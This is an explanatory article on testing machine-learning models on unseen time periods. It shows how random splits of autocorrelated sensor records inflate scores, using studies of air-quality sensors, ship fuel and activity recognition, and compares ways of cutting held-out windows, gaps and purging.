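# Testing machine-learning models on unseen time periods: held-out windows, error statistics and what a low mean squared error shows

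## What does a test on an unseen period measure?

Machine-learning models are often used to estimate quantities from instrument readings, such as the concentration of a gas in a street, the fuel a ship burns in an hour or the charge left in a battery. To test such a model, its builders normally leave the data from some stretch of time, called a held-out window, out of the fitting, then compare the model's predictions for that window with what the instruments recorded. The average error on the window tends to become the headline figure of the study. Readers then take it as an indication of how well the model will perform in future use, which is justified only under an assumption that records from a running sensor usually violate.

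Low-cost sensors for nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant that comes largely from traffic, measure a voltage that changes when the gas reacts at an electrode. Heat and humidity also change the voltage, so the raw signal doesn't reliably show how much gas is present. The usual solution is to calibrate the device by placing it beside an expensive reference instrument for some months, then fitting a model that predicts the reference value from the device's readings. *A temporal deep learning framework for calibration of low-cost air quality sensors* (Sengupta, Bush and colleagues, 2026) does this with a year of nitrogen dioxide data, from May 2020 to May 2021, collected next to an official monitoring station in Oxford. The device logged two electrode voltages, its own rough concentration reading, the temperature and the relative humidity, all as 15-minute averages. The model, a neural network that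 processes records in sequence, estimates a concentration from the latest twelve records (three hours). If the calibration works, the device can be moved to a street that has no reference instrument.

### Training, validation and test sets

The builder of such a model divides the records into three parts: a training set, a validation set and a test set. The fitting procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions on the training set come close to the reference values. The builder uses the validation set to make choices that the fitting does not. Sengupta and colleagues tried five window lengths between 8 and 24 records, four batch sizes and a range of learning rates (the last two govern how the fitting proceeds), and kept the combination with the best validation score. After all these choices are made, the builder scores the model once on the test set. In Oxford the proportions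 were 70, 20 and 10 per cent.

The most common score is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between prediction and measurement. A model's MSE on its own training records understates its error on new ones, a point that *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (Arlot and Celisse, 2009) traces back to work by Larson in 1931. For ordinary linear regression with n training records and p inputs, a formula gives the size of the gap if the true relation is linear with independent noise of constant variance. On average, the training MSE is then (n − p − 1)/(n + p + 1) times the MSE on fresh measurements at the same input values. With fifty records and ten inputs, the ratio is 39/61, so the training MSE is on average more than a third too low. In Oxford, the MSE for nitrogen dioxide was roughly one and a half times as high on the test set as on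 the training set.

The validation score can also be too optimistic. If someone tries twenty settings and keeps the best, they have partly picked the one that happened to suit the validation records. Arlot and Celisse treat this as the same kind of optimism that affects training error. This is why a separate test set is needed. The effect is barely visible in the Oxford study, where the validation and test errors for nitrogen dioxide are almost equal.

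### The expected error, and when a test estimates it

Write x for the inputs at one moment, y for the reference value and f for the fitted model. A user cares about the expected error,

L(f) = E[(y − f(x))²],

which is the average squared miss over the records that the device will meet in use. Nobody can compute it, because those records do not exist yet. The test MSE stands in for it. With m test records it is

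MSE = (1/m) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))².

The test MSE is an unbiased estimate of L(f) if every record, past and future, is an independent draw from one distribution. The test records had no influence on f, so the squared error on each of them has mean L(f), and so does the average of m such errors. Any one test MSE may still be above or below L(f) by chance. Arlot and Celisse write that held-back data "can play the role of new data" as soon as the draws are independent and identically distributed. They also note that f was fitted on only part of the data, and a model refitted on all of it would usually do slightly better, so the test MSE tends to slightly overstate the final model's error.

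The test MSE estimates a model's average error on future records only if two conditions hold. The test records have to be independent of the training records, or the model has in effect already been fitted to them. Future records also have to come from the same distribution as the test records, because otherwise the test MSE estimates the average error for a different distribution. Sensor data that arrive in time order tend to violate both conditions.

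### Neighbouring records resemble each other

The nitrogen dioxide level at 10:15 is usually close to the level at 10:00. The same is true of temperature, humidity and other unlogged factors that disturb the sensor. Autocorrelation, the correlation of a series with its own values some steps earlier, measures this similarity.

A random split assigns individual records to the training and test sets by chance, regardless of when the device recorded them. The 10:15 record may land in the test set while 10:00 and 10:30 are in the training set, and a model that has only stored its training records can then get 10:15 nearly right by copying one of them. Kuehnert and Dramsch (2025), in *Machine learning validation*, a slide deck from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, equate random splits of a time series with interpolation. *On Neighbourhood Cross Validation* (2024) states that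 leaving out one point at a time from positively autocorrelated data underestimates the prediction error of a model that overfits, meaning one that has fitted the noise in its training records. A builder who selects models this way will therefore tend to choose one that is too complex.

Leakage is information that reaches the model in training or selection but would not be available in use. Resemblance between neighbours is one source of it, and rescaling the data can be another. If a builder rescales every temperature by the mean and spread of the whole year, including the test months, the training inputs contain some information about those months. Kuehnert and Dramsch list this mistake, along with duplicate rows that end up on both sides of the split.

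### The distribution changes

*Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in the joint distribution of inputs and target. Since P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), the change can be in the inputs or in the relation between inputs and target. The inputs change if, for example, a hot July exposes the device to temperatures that were rare in the training data. The relation changes if the electrode wears, so that the same voltage at the same temperature now indicates more gas than it did a year ago. Kuehnert and Dramsch call the first kind of change data drift and the second concept drift, and they describe concept drift as devastating for machine learning.

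A model that has correctly learned how heat affects the voltage will still predict well in the hot July. Electrode wear changes the voltage that goes with a given input. A model with frozen parameters will therefore predict poorly once the electrode is worn, however well it once fitted, unless something among its inputs reveals the wear.

*Online gas classification at the edge* (2026) lists a slowly shifting baseline, a loss of sensitivity and changes in selectivity (which gases the sensor responds to) as normal over a gas sensor's life. These are forms of sensor drift, a gradual change in a sensor's response to the same true value. Drift also makes the two factors harder to separate, because a weaker cell puts out different voltages, so the inputs change along with the relation. De Vito and colleagues collected one of the field's standard public datasets, which holds 9,358 hourly records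 from five metal-oxide sensors placed beside a certified analyser at road level in an Italian city. According to *Variational Autoencoder for Calibration* (2025), this dataset shows both concept drift and sensor drift. The assumption behind the test MSE therefore fails on a dataset on which many calibration methods have been scored.

The input range, meaning the span of values that each input took in the training data, is a cruder but also useful notion. If temperatures in the training months ran from −2 to 24 °C, a reading at 31 °C lies outside the range and the model has to extrapolate. Anyone can check this from the device's own log. A change in the relation between the inputs and the target is harder to detect, because you need reference values to see the errors and the device in the street has no reference instrument beside it.

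### Estimating a present value and forecasting a later one

Authors who write about sensors use "prediction" for both estimation and forecasting. Estimation means working out the present value of a quantity from other readings taken at the same moment, as the calibrated gas sensor does. Engineers also call this soft sensing or virtual sensing. Forecasting means working out a later value from the data available at some moment, called the forecast origin.

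Estimators often use past readings too, which makes them easier to confuse with forecasters. One task in the *MuViS* benchmark (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) is to estimate the charge in a battery from the last twelve seconds of current, voltage and temperature. The target is the charge at the end of those twelve seconds, which a physical sensor could in principle have measured, and the paper states that this is not forecasting. *Time Series Extrinsic Regression* (2020) introduced the name in its title for a closely related task, and gave heart rate as an example of a target that forecasting models would not help with. According to *Unsupervised Feature Based Algorithms for Time Series Extrinsic Regression* (2023), the name includes "extrinsic" because forecasters were already using "time series regression" for a forecasting method.

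Peng, Khuat and colleagues (2026), in *Multipath Adaptive Gated Bottleneck Latent ODE with Raman Data Fusion*, need one system that both estimates missing measurements and forecasts future ones. They work with drug-producing cell cultures that grow in bioreactors for about two weeks, where staff typically measure substances such as lactate only once or twice a day. A soft sensor infers the missing values from Raman spectra, which are patterns of scattered laser light. A forecasting model then uses all the data up to day 3 to predict the rest of the run, as much as eleven days ahead. They chose day 3 because runs that look alike early on can diverge after day 4. Even a perfect soft sensor would show the divergence only on the day it happened, when it may be too late to step in.

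Estimation and forecasting differ in which data the model may use, and so in what counts as leakage. An estimator may use the current temperature, but a forecaster may not use tomorrow's temperature, only a forecast of it. *Forecasting and Model Evaluation*, a set of lecture notes, classes the use of future predictors as leakage. A model forecasting tomorrow's lactate can use today's lactate measurement. An estimator usually can't use past measurements of its target because, in the most common industrial case, according to *Causal feature selection framework for stable soft sensor modeling* (2026), the target can be observed only in the laboratory during model building, and not in operation.

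The Oxford model is meant to correct a sensor, but its twelve input records end one step before the target, so formally it forecasts the next quarter of an hour. Its inputs also include recent values of the pollutant. If those are the device's own readings, there is no problem. If they come from the reference station, the device would lose them when it moved to another street, and the test score would depend heavily on the fact that nitrogen dioxide often changes little in fifteen minutes. Either is possible, because Sengupta and colleagues exclude the target channel from the inputs in one passage and describe the lagged values as autoregressive context (the target's own past) in another.

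### Three questions for one test

Even with the job settled, the same error figure can answer different questions, depending on which records the builder held out.

A model may only need to work on new records from the same period as its training data. For example, someone might have a year of reference data with gaps, say because the analyser was out for servicing, and want to fill them using the cheap sensor. Training records exist on both sides of every gap, so learning from neighbouring records is not leakage here. But these gaps may last hours or days, so a test that removes single quarter-hours would be too easy.

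A test on a later period with similar conditions measures whether the model works once the reference instrument has been removed, while the device remains in place and weather and traffic stay much the same. No later record is available to the model.

One question is whether the model works under new conditions, such as a heatwave beyond the input range, a street across town, or an electrode after two years of service. This is the question that buyers of such devices are most likely to have in mind.

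Yun, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Sensor Calibration for Indoor Air Quality Monitoring*, ran separate tests along these lines. Their data cover January to July 2026 and come from pairs of low-cost and reference sensors at five spots in a university laboratory. They point out that conventional calibration assumes the relation between the two sensors is stable over time. To check that, they train on the first half of each series, validate on the next tenth and score the last 40 per cent in four successive periods. Another test trains a model at one spot and scores it at the other four, and another scores only periods selected using a log of open windows and doors. The ranking of the models changed from test to test, which is decent evidence that the tests answer different questions.

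Even so, a later period is hard to separate from new conditions. Yun and colleagues treat the last 40 per cent of the data as a test of gradual drift inside the sensors, without abrupt outside events. But a series that runs from January to July also includes a change of season, so growing error could come from the drift or the season.

The Oxford study has a similar problem. Besides the test set, Sengupta and colleagues scored their nitrogen dioxide model on one extra week, 23 to 30 May 2021, and the MSE there was about two and a half times the test-set figure. They report splitting the records 70-20-10 but not whether they did so by date or at random. If they split at random, the test set measured error on new records from the same period as the training data, and the extra week measured error on a later period. If they split by date, both figures describe later periods, and either conditions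 changed in that last week or a single week is too short to support much of a conclusion.

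## Why do randomly shuffled test sets flatter models built on sensor records?

The Oxford device logged a record every fifteen minutes, but many instruments log one every second. At that rate, the same model can score almost perfectly on a random split and worse than a constant guess on a chronological split, which trains on earlier records and tests on later ones.

### How near the closest training record is

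If a model builder shuffles a long series and puts 80 per cent of the records in the training set and the rest in the test set, the records just before and after any test record each have a 20 per cent chance of being test records too. The chance that both are is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, so 96 per cent of test records have at least one adjacent record in the training set. Nearly all the others have a training record two steps away.

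To see what such a neighbour is worth, take a series with constant mean and variance σ², in which two values k steps apart have a correlation of exp(−k/T). T sets how quickly the series forgets its past: after T steps the correlation has fallen to about 0.37. Now imagine a "model" that just copies the training value k steps away. Its error is

MSE = E[(yₜ − yₜ₋ₖ)²] = σ² + σ² − 2σ² exp(−k/T) = 2σ² (1 − exp(−k/T)).

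The variance σ² appears twice because both values vary, and the subtracted term is twice their covariance.

Many studies report R², which is one minus the MSE divided by the variance of the test values. A perfect model scores 1, always predicting the mean of the test values scores 0, and a model that does worse than that has a negative R². With one reading a second and T = 600 seconds, copying the adjacent record gives an MSE of 0.0033σ², or an R² of about 0.997, although copying requires no knowledge of the system being measured. If both neighbours are in the training set, their best weighted average gives half that MSE.

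What matters is the time between records relative to T. With T still at ten minutes, copying the adjacent record gives these scores:

| Time between records | Correlation of neighbours | R² from copying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| 10 seconds | 0.983 | 0.967 |
| 1 minute | 0.905 | 0.81 |
| 5 minutes | 0.607 | 0.21 |
| 15 minutes | 0.223 | −0.55 |

Shuffling fifteen-minute data is not always safe, though. If a pollutant's level had a T of six hours, copying the previous reading would still score 0.92. The exponential form is also an idealisation. Random instrument noise makes neighbouring readings less alike, so copying will usually score somewhat lower on real series than in the table.

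### The ship-fuel study

In *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models*, Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of split on data from the CCGS Sir Wilfrid Laurier, a Canadian Coast Guard icebreaker that received new main engines in 2024. The data run from August 2024 to June 2025 at one record a second. Out of about 26 million records, the researchers kept 3.88 million from steady cruising, meaning stretches of more than 20 minutes when the ship made at least 7 knots and its fuel flow, speed, rudder angle and heading all stayed close to their five-minute averages. They then trimmed two and a half minutes from both ends of each stretch.

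This filter suits a study of cruising, but it also makes neighbouring records even more alike. Apart from a few outliers removed later, every stretch in the data lasts at least 15 minutes, or 900 records. A random 80:20 split puts about 720 of those 900 records in the training set.

The target was the total fuel flow of the three main engines in litres per hour. The inputs were the ship's speed over ground, wind, waves and swell (including their directions relative to the ship), the mean draft (how deep the hull sits) and the trim (the difference in draft between bow and stern). Chittamuru and colleagues left out past fuel values, engine speed and thrust because the model is meant for voyage planners. They need an estimate before the ship sails, when there are no such readings for the leg ahead.

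They fitted six models with default settings. Ordinary regression, ridge, lasso and elastic net are linear, and the last three penalise large coefficients. Random Forest averages decision trees fitted to different resamples of the data, while XGBoost adds trees one after another, each fitted to correct the errors left by those before it. They scored every model on a random 80:20 split, and again after training on the earliest 80 per cent of the records and testing on the latest 20 per cent.

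| Model | R², random | R², chronological | RMSE, random (L/h) | RMSE, chronological (L/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and ridge regression | 0.80 | 0.84 | 77 | 65 |
| Lasso | 0.79 | 0.82 | 79 | 68 |
| Elastic net | 0.71 | 0.72 | 93 | 86 |
| Random Forest | 0.99 | −0.36 | 17 | 188 |
| XGBoost | 0.98 | −0.10 | 23 | 169 |

RMSE is the square root of the MSE, so Random Forest's MSE was more than a hundred times as high on the later period as on the shuffled test set. Over 99 per cent of its predictions fell within 15 per cent of the measured fuel flow under the random split, compared with 58 per cent under the chronological split. A builder using the random split would have picked Random Forest, which was the worst of the six models at predicting the last fifth of this record.

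Two common checks failed to reveal the problem. The first compares training error with test error to look for overfitting. For XGBoost under the random split these were 23.0 and 23.1 L/h, which makes the model look as if it generalises very well. The second repeats the split with different random seeds, in case the first draw was lucky. Chittamuru and colleagues did this ten times, and Random Forest's test RMSE averaged 17.33 L/h, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The ten results agree because in every split about 96 per cent of the test records have a neighbour in the training set. With this many records, the result hardly depends on which ones the shuffle picks, so the spread across seeds is small even though every split shares the same bias.

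Random shuffling is also the norm in this field. Chittamuru and colleagues list eleven earlier studies that model ship fuel use or power from frequent sensor data. Ten used random splits. Two of those ten also tested on whole voyages the model hadn't seen, and only the eleventh tested on later months. One of the ten, by Xie and colleagues (2023), reports an R² of 0.9977 from ten random splits of just over four days of one-second data from an oil tanker. By the formula above, copying the record one second away would reach that score if T were about fifteen minutes, so the score doesn't show whether their model did more than copy.

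### What the fall in the ship study does and doesn't isolate

The chronological split took the neighbours out of the training set, but it also moved the test to a period when conditions may have been different. So leakage may not explain the whole drop from 0.99 to −0.36.

The linear models did slightly better on the later period, so fuel flow hadn't become harder to predict in general. In a separate test with tuned settings, Chittamuru and colleagues held out each fifth of the earlier data in turn and trained on the rest, including data from after the held-out stretch. R² averaged 0.41 for Random Forest and 0.53 for ridge regression. So the trees already did worse than ridge regression when the held-out records formed long continuous blocks, and they did worse still on the last fifth of the record.

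Slowly changing inputs probably explain how a model with no past fuel values among its inputs could reproduce the fuel flow of neighbouring records. Draft changes only between port calls. The wave and swell figures come from a weather archive with one value an hour on a coarse grid, and the researchers interpolated them down to the second. A particular combination of draft, wave height, swell height and heading may occur on only one afternoon in the whole record, so together these inputs work almost like a timestamp. A tree model splits the data into small groups by input value, so it can put the records from that afternoon in a group of their own and predict the fuel flow that the ship had then.

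If so, the model also benefits from everything that stayed constant that afternoon but isn't among the inputs, such as the current or how many engines were running. A linear model has too few parameters to do the same, which would explain why random splitting didn't improve its score.

Chittamuru and colleagues say that a randomly split model has in effect already seen its test conditions, and they offer a related account of why the trees failed later. Draft took several values in the training data but stayed at 5.995 m throughout the last fifth, so what the trees had learned from differences in draft could not help them tell one test record from another. Draft was one of the three most influential inputs for both tree models. They also note that trees can't predict beyond the fuel values in their training data. But none of this shows directly that the models identified moments, so that remains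 an explanation and not a finding. One way to check would be to refit the trees on draft and weather alone. Fuel flow depends mostly on the ship's speed, so a high score on a random split would then be hard to explain in any other way.

### Overlapping input windows

The leakage is easier to see when the model's input is a short segment of the signal, called an input window. Engineers often cut a recording into overlapping windows. If each window covers 30 readings and starts one reading after the previous one, neighbouring windows share 29 readings. Shuffling these windows before dividing them into training and test sets puts nearly identical windows in both sets.

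This has been common practice in human activity recognition, where a model has to work out from motion sensors what a person is doing. Tello, Degeler and Lazovik (2023), in *Too Good To Be True*, list eighteen studies from 2017 to 2023 that cut windows and then split them at random. In one of their own comparisons, they cut data from motion, door and temperature sensors in a home into windows of 30 sensor events, each starting one event after the previous window. A Random Forest reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each activity) of 92.9 per cent on a random split, but only 60.1 per cent when they kept all the windows from the same date on the same side of the split.

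Tello and colleagues grouped the windows by person for two other datasets, from body-worn sensors, and balanced accuracy fell from 90.9 to 85.5 per cent on one and from 97.6 to 85.5 per cent on the other. Some of that drop is genuine, because people move differently and a model should be less accurate on someone it wasn't trained on. Several earlier authors had attributed such gaps entirely to these differences between people. The home data are better evidence against that explanation, because the sensors and the household were the same on both sides of the split and only the dates differed.

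*Subject Cross Validation in Human Activity Recognition* (2019) reports that shuffled cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set, overestimated performance by about 10 per cent, and by 16 per cent when the windows overlapped. Overlapping windows didn't improve models' performance on people who weren't in the training data. Anyone who chooses the amount of overlap by a shuffled test will therefore tend to choose more than is useful. Tello and colleagues review a study of logging crews wearing smartwatches in which windows with 90 per cent overlap gave the best accuracies.

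Randomly shuffled test sets also flatter newer models. In *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning*, Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict how far damage had progressed in a bearing, using vibration data from a test rig that ran the bearing until it failed. With windows that moved forward one row at a time and a random split, the network was right 99.9 per cent of the time. They then cut the recording into 44 chunks and assigned whole chunks to training or testing before making windows within each chunk. Over five training runs, accuracy fell to an average of 30 per cent, about what random guessing would score, and ranged from 20 to 60 per cent.

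The bearing task is an extreme case because of its labels. Nobody had measured the damage, so Shamim and colleagues derived the classes from position in the run. In their final scheme, the first 55 per cent of the recording is one class, the next 25 per cent another and the rest a third. A model can therefore classify a window by working out when it was recorded, and a nearly identical training window is enough for that. However, the chunked data left only 368 windows for training, and Shamim and colleagues attribute the poor, unstable result to this scarcity. A fair test on much more data might have given a figure well above 30 per cent, and so a smaller fall.

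### Smaller effects, and changed rankings

Outside sensor data, the inflation from a random split can be slight. Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, studied models that predict clicks on online ads, using a public log of 40 million ad displays over ten days in October 2014. Liu trained a logistic regression and two neural networks on five days of data and tested them on each of the next four days. Liu compared these results with those from the same models on a random split of all ten days. The measure was AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen clicked ad a higher score than a randomly chosen unclicked one.

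On the first day after training, the random split gave an AUC 0.0135 to 0.0163 higher across all three models and three random seeds. When Liu moved the training days forward by one, the difference on the first test day vanished (it was between −0.0009 and +0.0008), but it returned two and three days later, at 0.0087 to 0.0189. Part of the original difference may also come from the random split having about 20 per cent more training data. As with the ship, the agreement between seeds did not show that the difference depended on the choice of days.

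A likely reason for the small effect is that consecutive rows in an advertising log are different displays, usually to different people, so whether one person clicked is little help in predicting whether the next will. A ship's fuel flow, by contrast, carries over from one second to the next. In the advertising log, the random split mostly adds information about the days being tested.

Even slightly inflated scores can change which model looks best. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) assembled eight industrial datasets, with tasks such as predicting delivery times, house prices and the weather. They compared four models on random and time-based splits of equal size, averaging over three splits of each kind and fifteen seeds. The ranking of the models changed, and XGBoost's lead over neural networks shrank on most of the datasets when the test data came from a later period.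 They suggest that tree models may do well on random splits partly by exploiting leakage through time, which fits the ship results from two years later.

Their models belong to an earlier generation. The results don't show that trees are a poor choice for later data, since XGBoost still had the second-best average rank of eighteen methods on the time-based splits. The collapse in the ship study seems to need a further explanation, such as near-duplicate records and a narrow range of conditions in training. Rubachev and colleagues also judged that 53 of 100 datasets from earlier benchmarks might drift with time. Only 15 had the timestamps that a time-based split requires, so for most of the others nobody can check how shuffling affected the published scores.

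### The case for shuffling

Some researchers shuffle on purpose, with good reason. In *Calibration Assessment of Low-Cost Carbon Dioxide Sensors*, Araújo, Silva and colleagues (2023) used readings taken every fifteen minutes by fourteen sensors that stood near reference instruments in Pittsburgh between August 2016 and February 2017. They drew their training records at random from the whole period because a continuous stretch might lack whole combinations of temperature and humidity. A model trained in winter and tested in spring would fail because its training data included no spring weather, and the bad score would be weak evidence about the method.

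Araújo and colleagues knew that this could make the test set depend on the training set, so they trained on only 20 per cent of the records and tested on the other 80. By the same arithmetic as before, 36 per cent of test records still have an adjacent training record, and 83 per cent have one within an hour. They also found no consistent strong correlation between the two sets and concluded that the sets were independent. But an overall correlation doesn't show how close each test record is to its nearest training record.

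Araújo and colleagues gave their model, a relative of Random Forest, the time each sensor had been in use as an input. This was the most important input on average, with 32.5 per cent of the total importance against 27.1 per cent for the sensor's own carbon dioxide reading. The model may have learned to correct for ageing, as they conclude. But time in use is different for every record, so it's also a timestamp, and a tree model could use it to find the training records from the same hour and return their reference values.

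They knew that an input with a unique value for every record can look more important than it is, so they refitted the models without the timestamp. The mean absolute error rose by between a third and 100 per cent, which they took as confirmation that the timestamp mattered. But they scored the refitted models on the same randomly drawn test records, where a timestamp could lower the error either by matching a test record to training records from about the same time or by correcting for ageing. A test on later months could separate the two effects, because timestamps from those months would match none in the training data.

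Araújo and colleagues are right about which seasonal conditions the training data should cover, but that doesn't justify putting single records into the test set at random. If the data span several seasons, the builder can hold out whole days or weeks from each, much as Tello and colleagues kept whole dates together. The training set still covers every season, and only test records near the edges of the held-out periods have close neighbours in it. If the data cover only winter and the sensor has to work in spring, the buyer needs to know about a bad score in spring.

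A shuffled test is more realistic for one use, correcting readings that have already been collected. Araújo and colleagues describe their method as this kind of post-processing calibration, for cases where there isn't enough data for a full calibration. The task is like filling gaps in a year of reference data, where learning from neighbouring records is not leakage. But a reference instrument is rarely present for a random fifth of all quarter-hours. More often, someone borrows one for a few weeks and then returns it, so the readings that need correcting are weeks or months away from the nearest reference value.

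## How should the held-out windows be cut?

Holding out whole stretches of time keeps most close neighbours of the test records out of the training set. The builder still has to decide where the stretches lie, how long they are and whether the model may train on data recorded after them. These choices should match how people will use the model, because each way of cutting the record measures the error for a different use.

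### Six schemes on twenty records

The table shows which of 20 records, numbered 1 to 20 in time order, the model trains on and which it predicts under six common schemes.

| Scheme | Training records | Test records |
|---|---|---|
| Single final window | 1–16 | 17–20 |
| Rolling origin, expanding | 1–4, then 1–8, 1–12, 1–16 | 5–8, then 9–12, 13–16, 17–20 |
| Rolling origin, sliding | 1–8, then 5–12, 9–16 | 9–12, then 13–16, 17–20 |
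| Contiguous blocks in turn | all other blocks, e.g. 1–8 and 13–20 | each block of four once, e.g. 9–12 |
| Independent blocks | 1–3, then 5–7, 9–11, 13–15, 17–19 | 4, then 8, 12, 16, 20 |
| Point by point | 1–8, then 1–9, 1–10 and so on | 9, then 10, 11 and so on |

The single final window mimics fitting a model once and then using it. It needs only one fit, but the result depends entirely on records 17 to 20. If conditions were unusual in that period, the builder has no other window for comparison. Another drawback is that it keeps the newest data out of training.

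A rolling-origin test repeats the evaluation at several forecast origins and averages the errors. The expanding version measures how well a model predicts when the builder refits it every four records on all the data collected so far. In the sliding version, the builder also drops the oldest records at each refit. Running both is an easy way to find out whether old data still help. If the sliding version has the lower error even though it trains on less data, the relation between inputs and target has probably changed.

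In the expanding version, the first model trains on four records and the last on sixteen, so the average mixes models of very different quality. Chittamuru and colleagues modified the scheme for their ship data. They cut the training period into ten parts, ignored the first five cumulative windows as too short, and split each of the others 80:20, so that all the folds had the same proportions. A window of 15 records would train on 12 and validate on 3, and the full 20 would train on 16 and validate on 4. But the validation stretches overlap. The ninth window validates on the stretch from 72 to 90 per cent of the way through the training period and the tenth on the stretch from 80 to 100 per cent, so some records count twice.

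Another variant, repeated holdout, draws the origins at random. Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, train on the 60 per cent of the series just before each origin and test on the 10 per cent just after it. With 20 records, they would train on 12 and test on 2, so the origin could fall anywhere from record 12 to record 18.

Testing contiguous blocks in turn puts every record in a test block exactly once. When records 9–12 are the test block, the model has training data from both sides of it. This is the right test for filling a four-record hole in a reference series. It doesn't match forecasting, because the training data include records from after the test block. If conditions change over time, the test will tend to understate the forecasting error.

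Independent blocks share no data. A separate model trains on the start of each block and predicts the end. This suits a record with separate regimes, such as voyages or seasons, and the spread of errors across blocks measures how consistently the method works from regime to regime. But each model trains on little data and is tested on the period immediately after its training period.

Researchers who work on data streams call the point-by-point scheme prequential evaluation. The model predicts record 9, then the builder adds the true value to the training data before the model predicts record 10. This measures the error of a system that learns continuously and gets the true value straight after each prediction. A company that forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand is roughly in that position, but a gas sensor in a street without a reference instrument never receives the true values.

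Studies use similar names for different ways of cutting the data. Cerqueira and colleagues use "blocked cross-validation" to mean holding out contiguous blocks in turn, while Chittamuru and colleagues use "blocked validation" to mean validation on independent blocks. It's worth checking which records each study used for training before comparing their figures.

None of these schemes determines how long a test window should be. A sensible default is the time the model will run between refits. If a city recalibrates its sensors twice a year, a test on the week after calibration covers only the easiest part of the period between calibrations.

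### How long should the gap be?

In the final-window example, record 17 comes directly after record 16. To leave a gap, the builder drops some records at the boundary, for instance by training on 1–14 and still testing on 17–20. When the builder tests contiguous blocks in turn, a block in the middle has a boundary on each side, so testing 9–12 with a gap of two records means training on 1–6 and 15–20.

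The gap between a test window and the training rows after it needs to be at least as long as the model's inputs reach back. Suppose a model predicts each value from the two before it, and the test window ends at record 12. The training row for record 13 then contains the true values of records 11 and 12, which are test targets, and the row for record 14 contains the value of record 12. Dropping both rows removes the overlap. Cerqueira and colleagues drop one record for each past value the model uses as an input.

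A longer gap is usually needed when the inputs miss slow influences on the target. If a ship sails against an unrecorded current for a whole afternoon, the model's errors will have the same sign for hours. When the training set ends halfway through that afternoon, a flexible model can fit the current's effect and predict the second half better, but this won't help it on other days. The gap needed therefore depends on the autocorrelation of the model's errors. If the inputs account for all the slow variation, the errors are unrelated from one record to the next, and there's little need for a gap however smooth the target is.

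To set the length, the builder fits a model and collects its errors on blocks it didn't train on, because a flexible model's errors on its training records can be close to zero. The builder then correlates these errors with the same errors one step earlier, two steps earlier, and so on, until the correlation is too small to tell apart from noise. For n independent values, about 95 per cent of these estimated correlations fall within ±1.96/√n, which is ±0.044 for 2,000 hourly errors.

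*Neural Conjugate Aggregation* (Aytin, Demir and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of rule to data from three low-cost fine-particle sensors placed beside a reference instrument. The researchers cut the record into seven-day blocks separated by 36 unused hours, and assigned whole blocks to training, validation, testing or calibrating uncertainty estimates. This lets the model train on data from different parts of the year. The gaps take up 1.5 days in every 8.5, or about 18 per cent of the record.

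Aytin and colleagues chose a separation of 36 hours because it was the shortest at which the autocorrelation fell inside the 95 per cent band. The autocorrelation was outside the band at 24 hours and again at 48 and 72 hours. They attribute the later values to cycles over several days, which they distinguish from the short-range dependence that causes leakage.

A daily cycle could also have produced the dip at 36 hours, though. Suppose the autocorrelation at a lag of k hours is

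ρ(k) = 0.7 exp(−k/48) + 0.3 cos(2πk/24),

which is a slowly fading part plus a daily cycle. It equals 0.72 at 24 hours, 0.03 at 36 hours and 0.56 at 48 hours. At 36 hours the cycle is at its lowest point and almost exactly cancels the slow part, which on its own is still 0.33. A builder who picks the shortest lag inside the band would choose 36 hours here, even though the weather a day and a half earlier still has plenty to do with the errors. It would be safer to subtract the average daily cycle first, or to look for the lag after which the autocorrelation stays small.

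Aytin and colleagues also computed the autocorrelation from the raw differences between sensor and reference. Their model corrects the sensor readings using temperature, humidity, wind and the time of day, so its remaining errors may be correlated over a shorter time than the raw ones. The 36 hours could therefore be longer than necessary or too short, and finding out would require computing the autocorrelation from the fitted model's errors.

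Chittamuru and colleagues left no gap between windows. They acknowledge that records on either side of a boundary may describe nearly the same state of the ship, but judge the effect too small to explain their results. That seems right for the final test, which has one boundary and covers about nine days' worth of cruising records, so a few near-duplicate hours would hardly change the average.

### Labels that reach into the test period

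Sometimes the target covers a stretch of time. A maintenance model might predict the highest vibration over the next three records, so the label of record 6 depends on the measurements at records 7, 8 and 9. If the test block is records 9–12, record 6 is a training record whose label depends partly on the test period.

Purging means dropping every training record whose label overlaps the test period or the labels of test records. In this example, records 6, 7 and 8 must be dropped because their labels use at least one measurement from record 9 or later. Records 13 and 14 must also be dropped, because their labels share measurements with the label of test record 12, which uses records 13, 14 and 15. Record 15 can stay because its label starts at record 16.

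Purging before the test block also limits training to labels the builder could have known at the time. Someone who fits the model just after record 8 hasn't seen record 9, so the label for record 6 doesn't exist yet. If the label covers thirty days, the newest usable training record is always thirty days old, and a test without purging trains the model on a month of labels that nobody would have in practice.

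### Leaks that a correct split leaves open

Even if every training record is far enough from every test record, data preparation can still leak information about the test records to the model. The best-known example is rescaling by the mean and spread of the whole dataset. Filling in missing values can be worse. If record 18 is missing and is filled in with the average of records 17 and 19, a model that predicts record 19 from record 18 gets an input that is half based on the value it is predicting. Carrying the last known value forward avoids this.

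Choosing inputs can also leak information from the test records, even if no test value ends up in the training set. Suppose a builder has fifty independent records and a hundred candidate inputs, all unrelated to the target. The strongest of the hundred chance correlations will typically be about 0.4. If the builder picks that input using all fifty records, its correlation with the target in the test records will also average about 0.4, because those records helped to select it. If the builder picks an input using only the training records, its correlation in the test records will average zero.

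In the ship study, some choices made before the split may have lowered the measured error. Chittamuru and colleagues describe removing outliers before they describe dividing the data. For several channels, including fuel flow, they discarded any record more than 1.5 times the interquartile range (the distance between the first and third quartiles) below the first quartile or above the third. If they applied this rule to the whole dataset, the later months helped to set the limits. A bigger concern is that the rule removes test records with extreme fuel flow, which any model is likely to predict worst. A voyage planner can't exclude such hours in advance, because fuel flow is what the planner wants to know. The filter that selects steady cruising also uses fuel flow.

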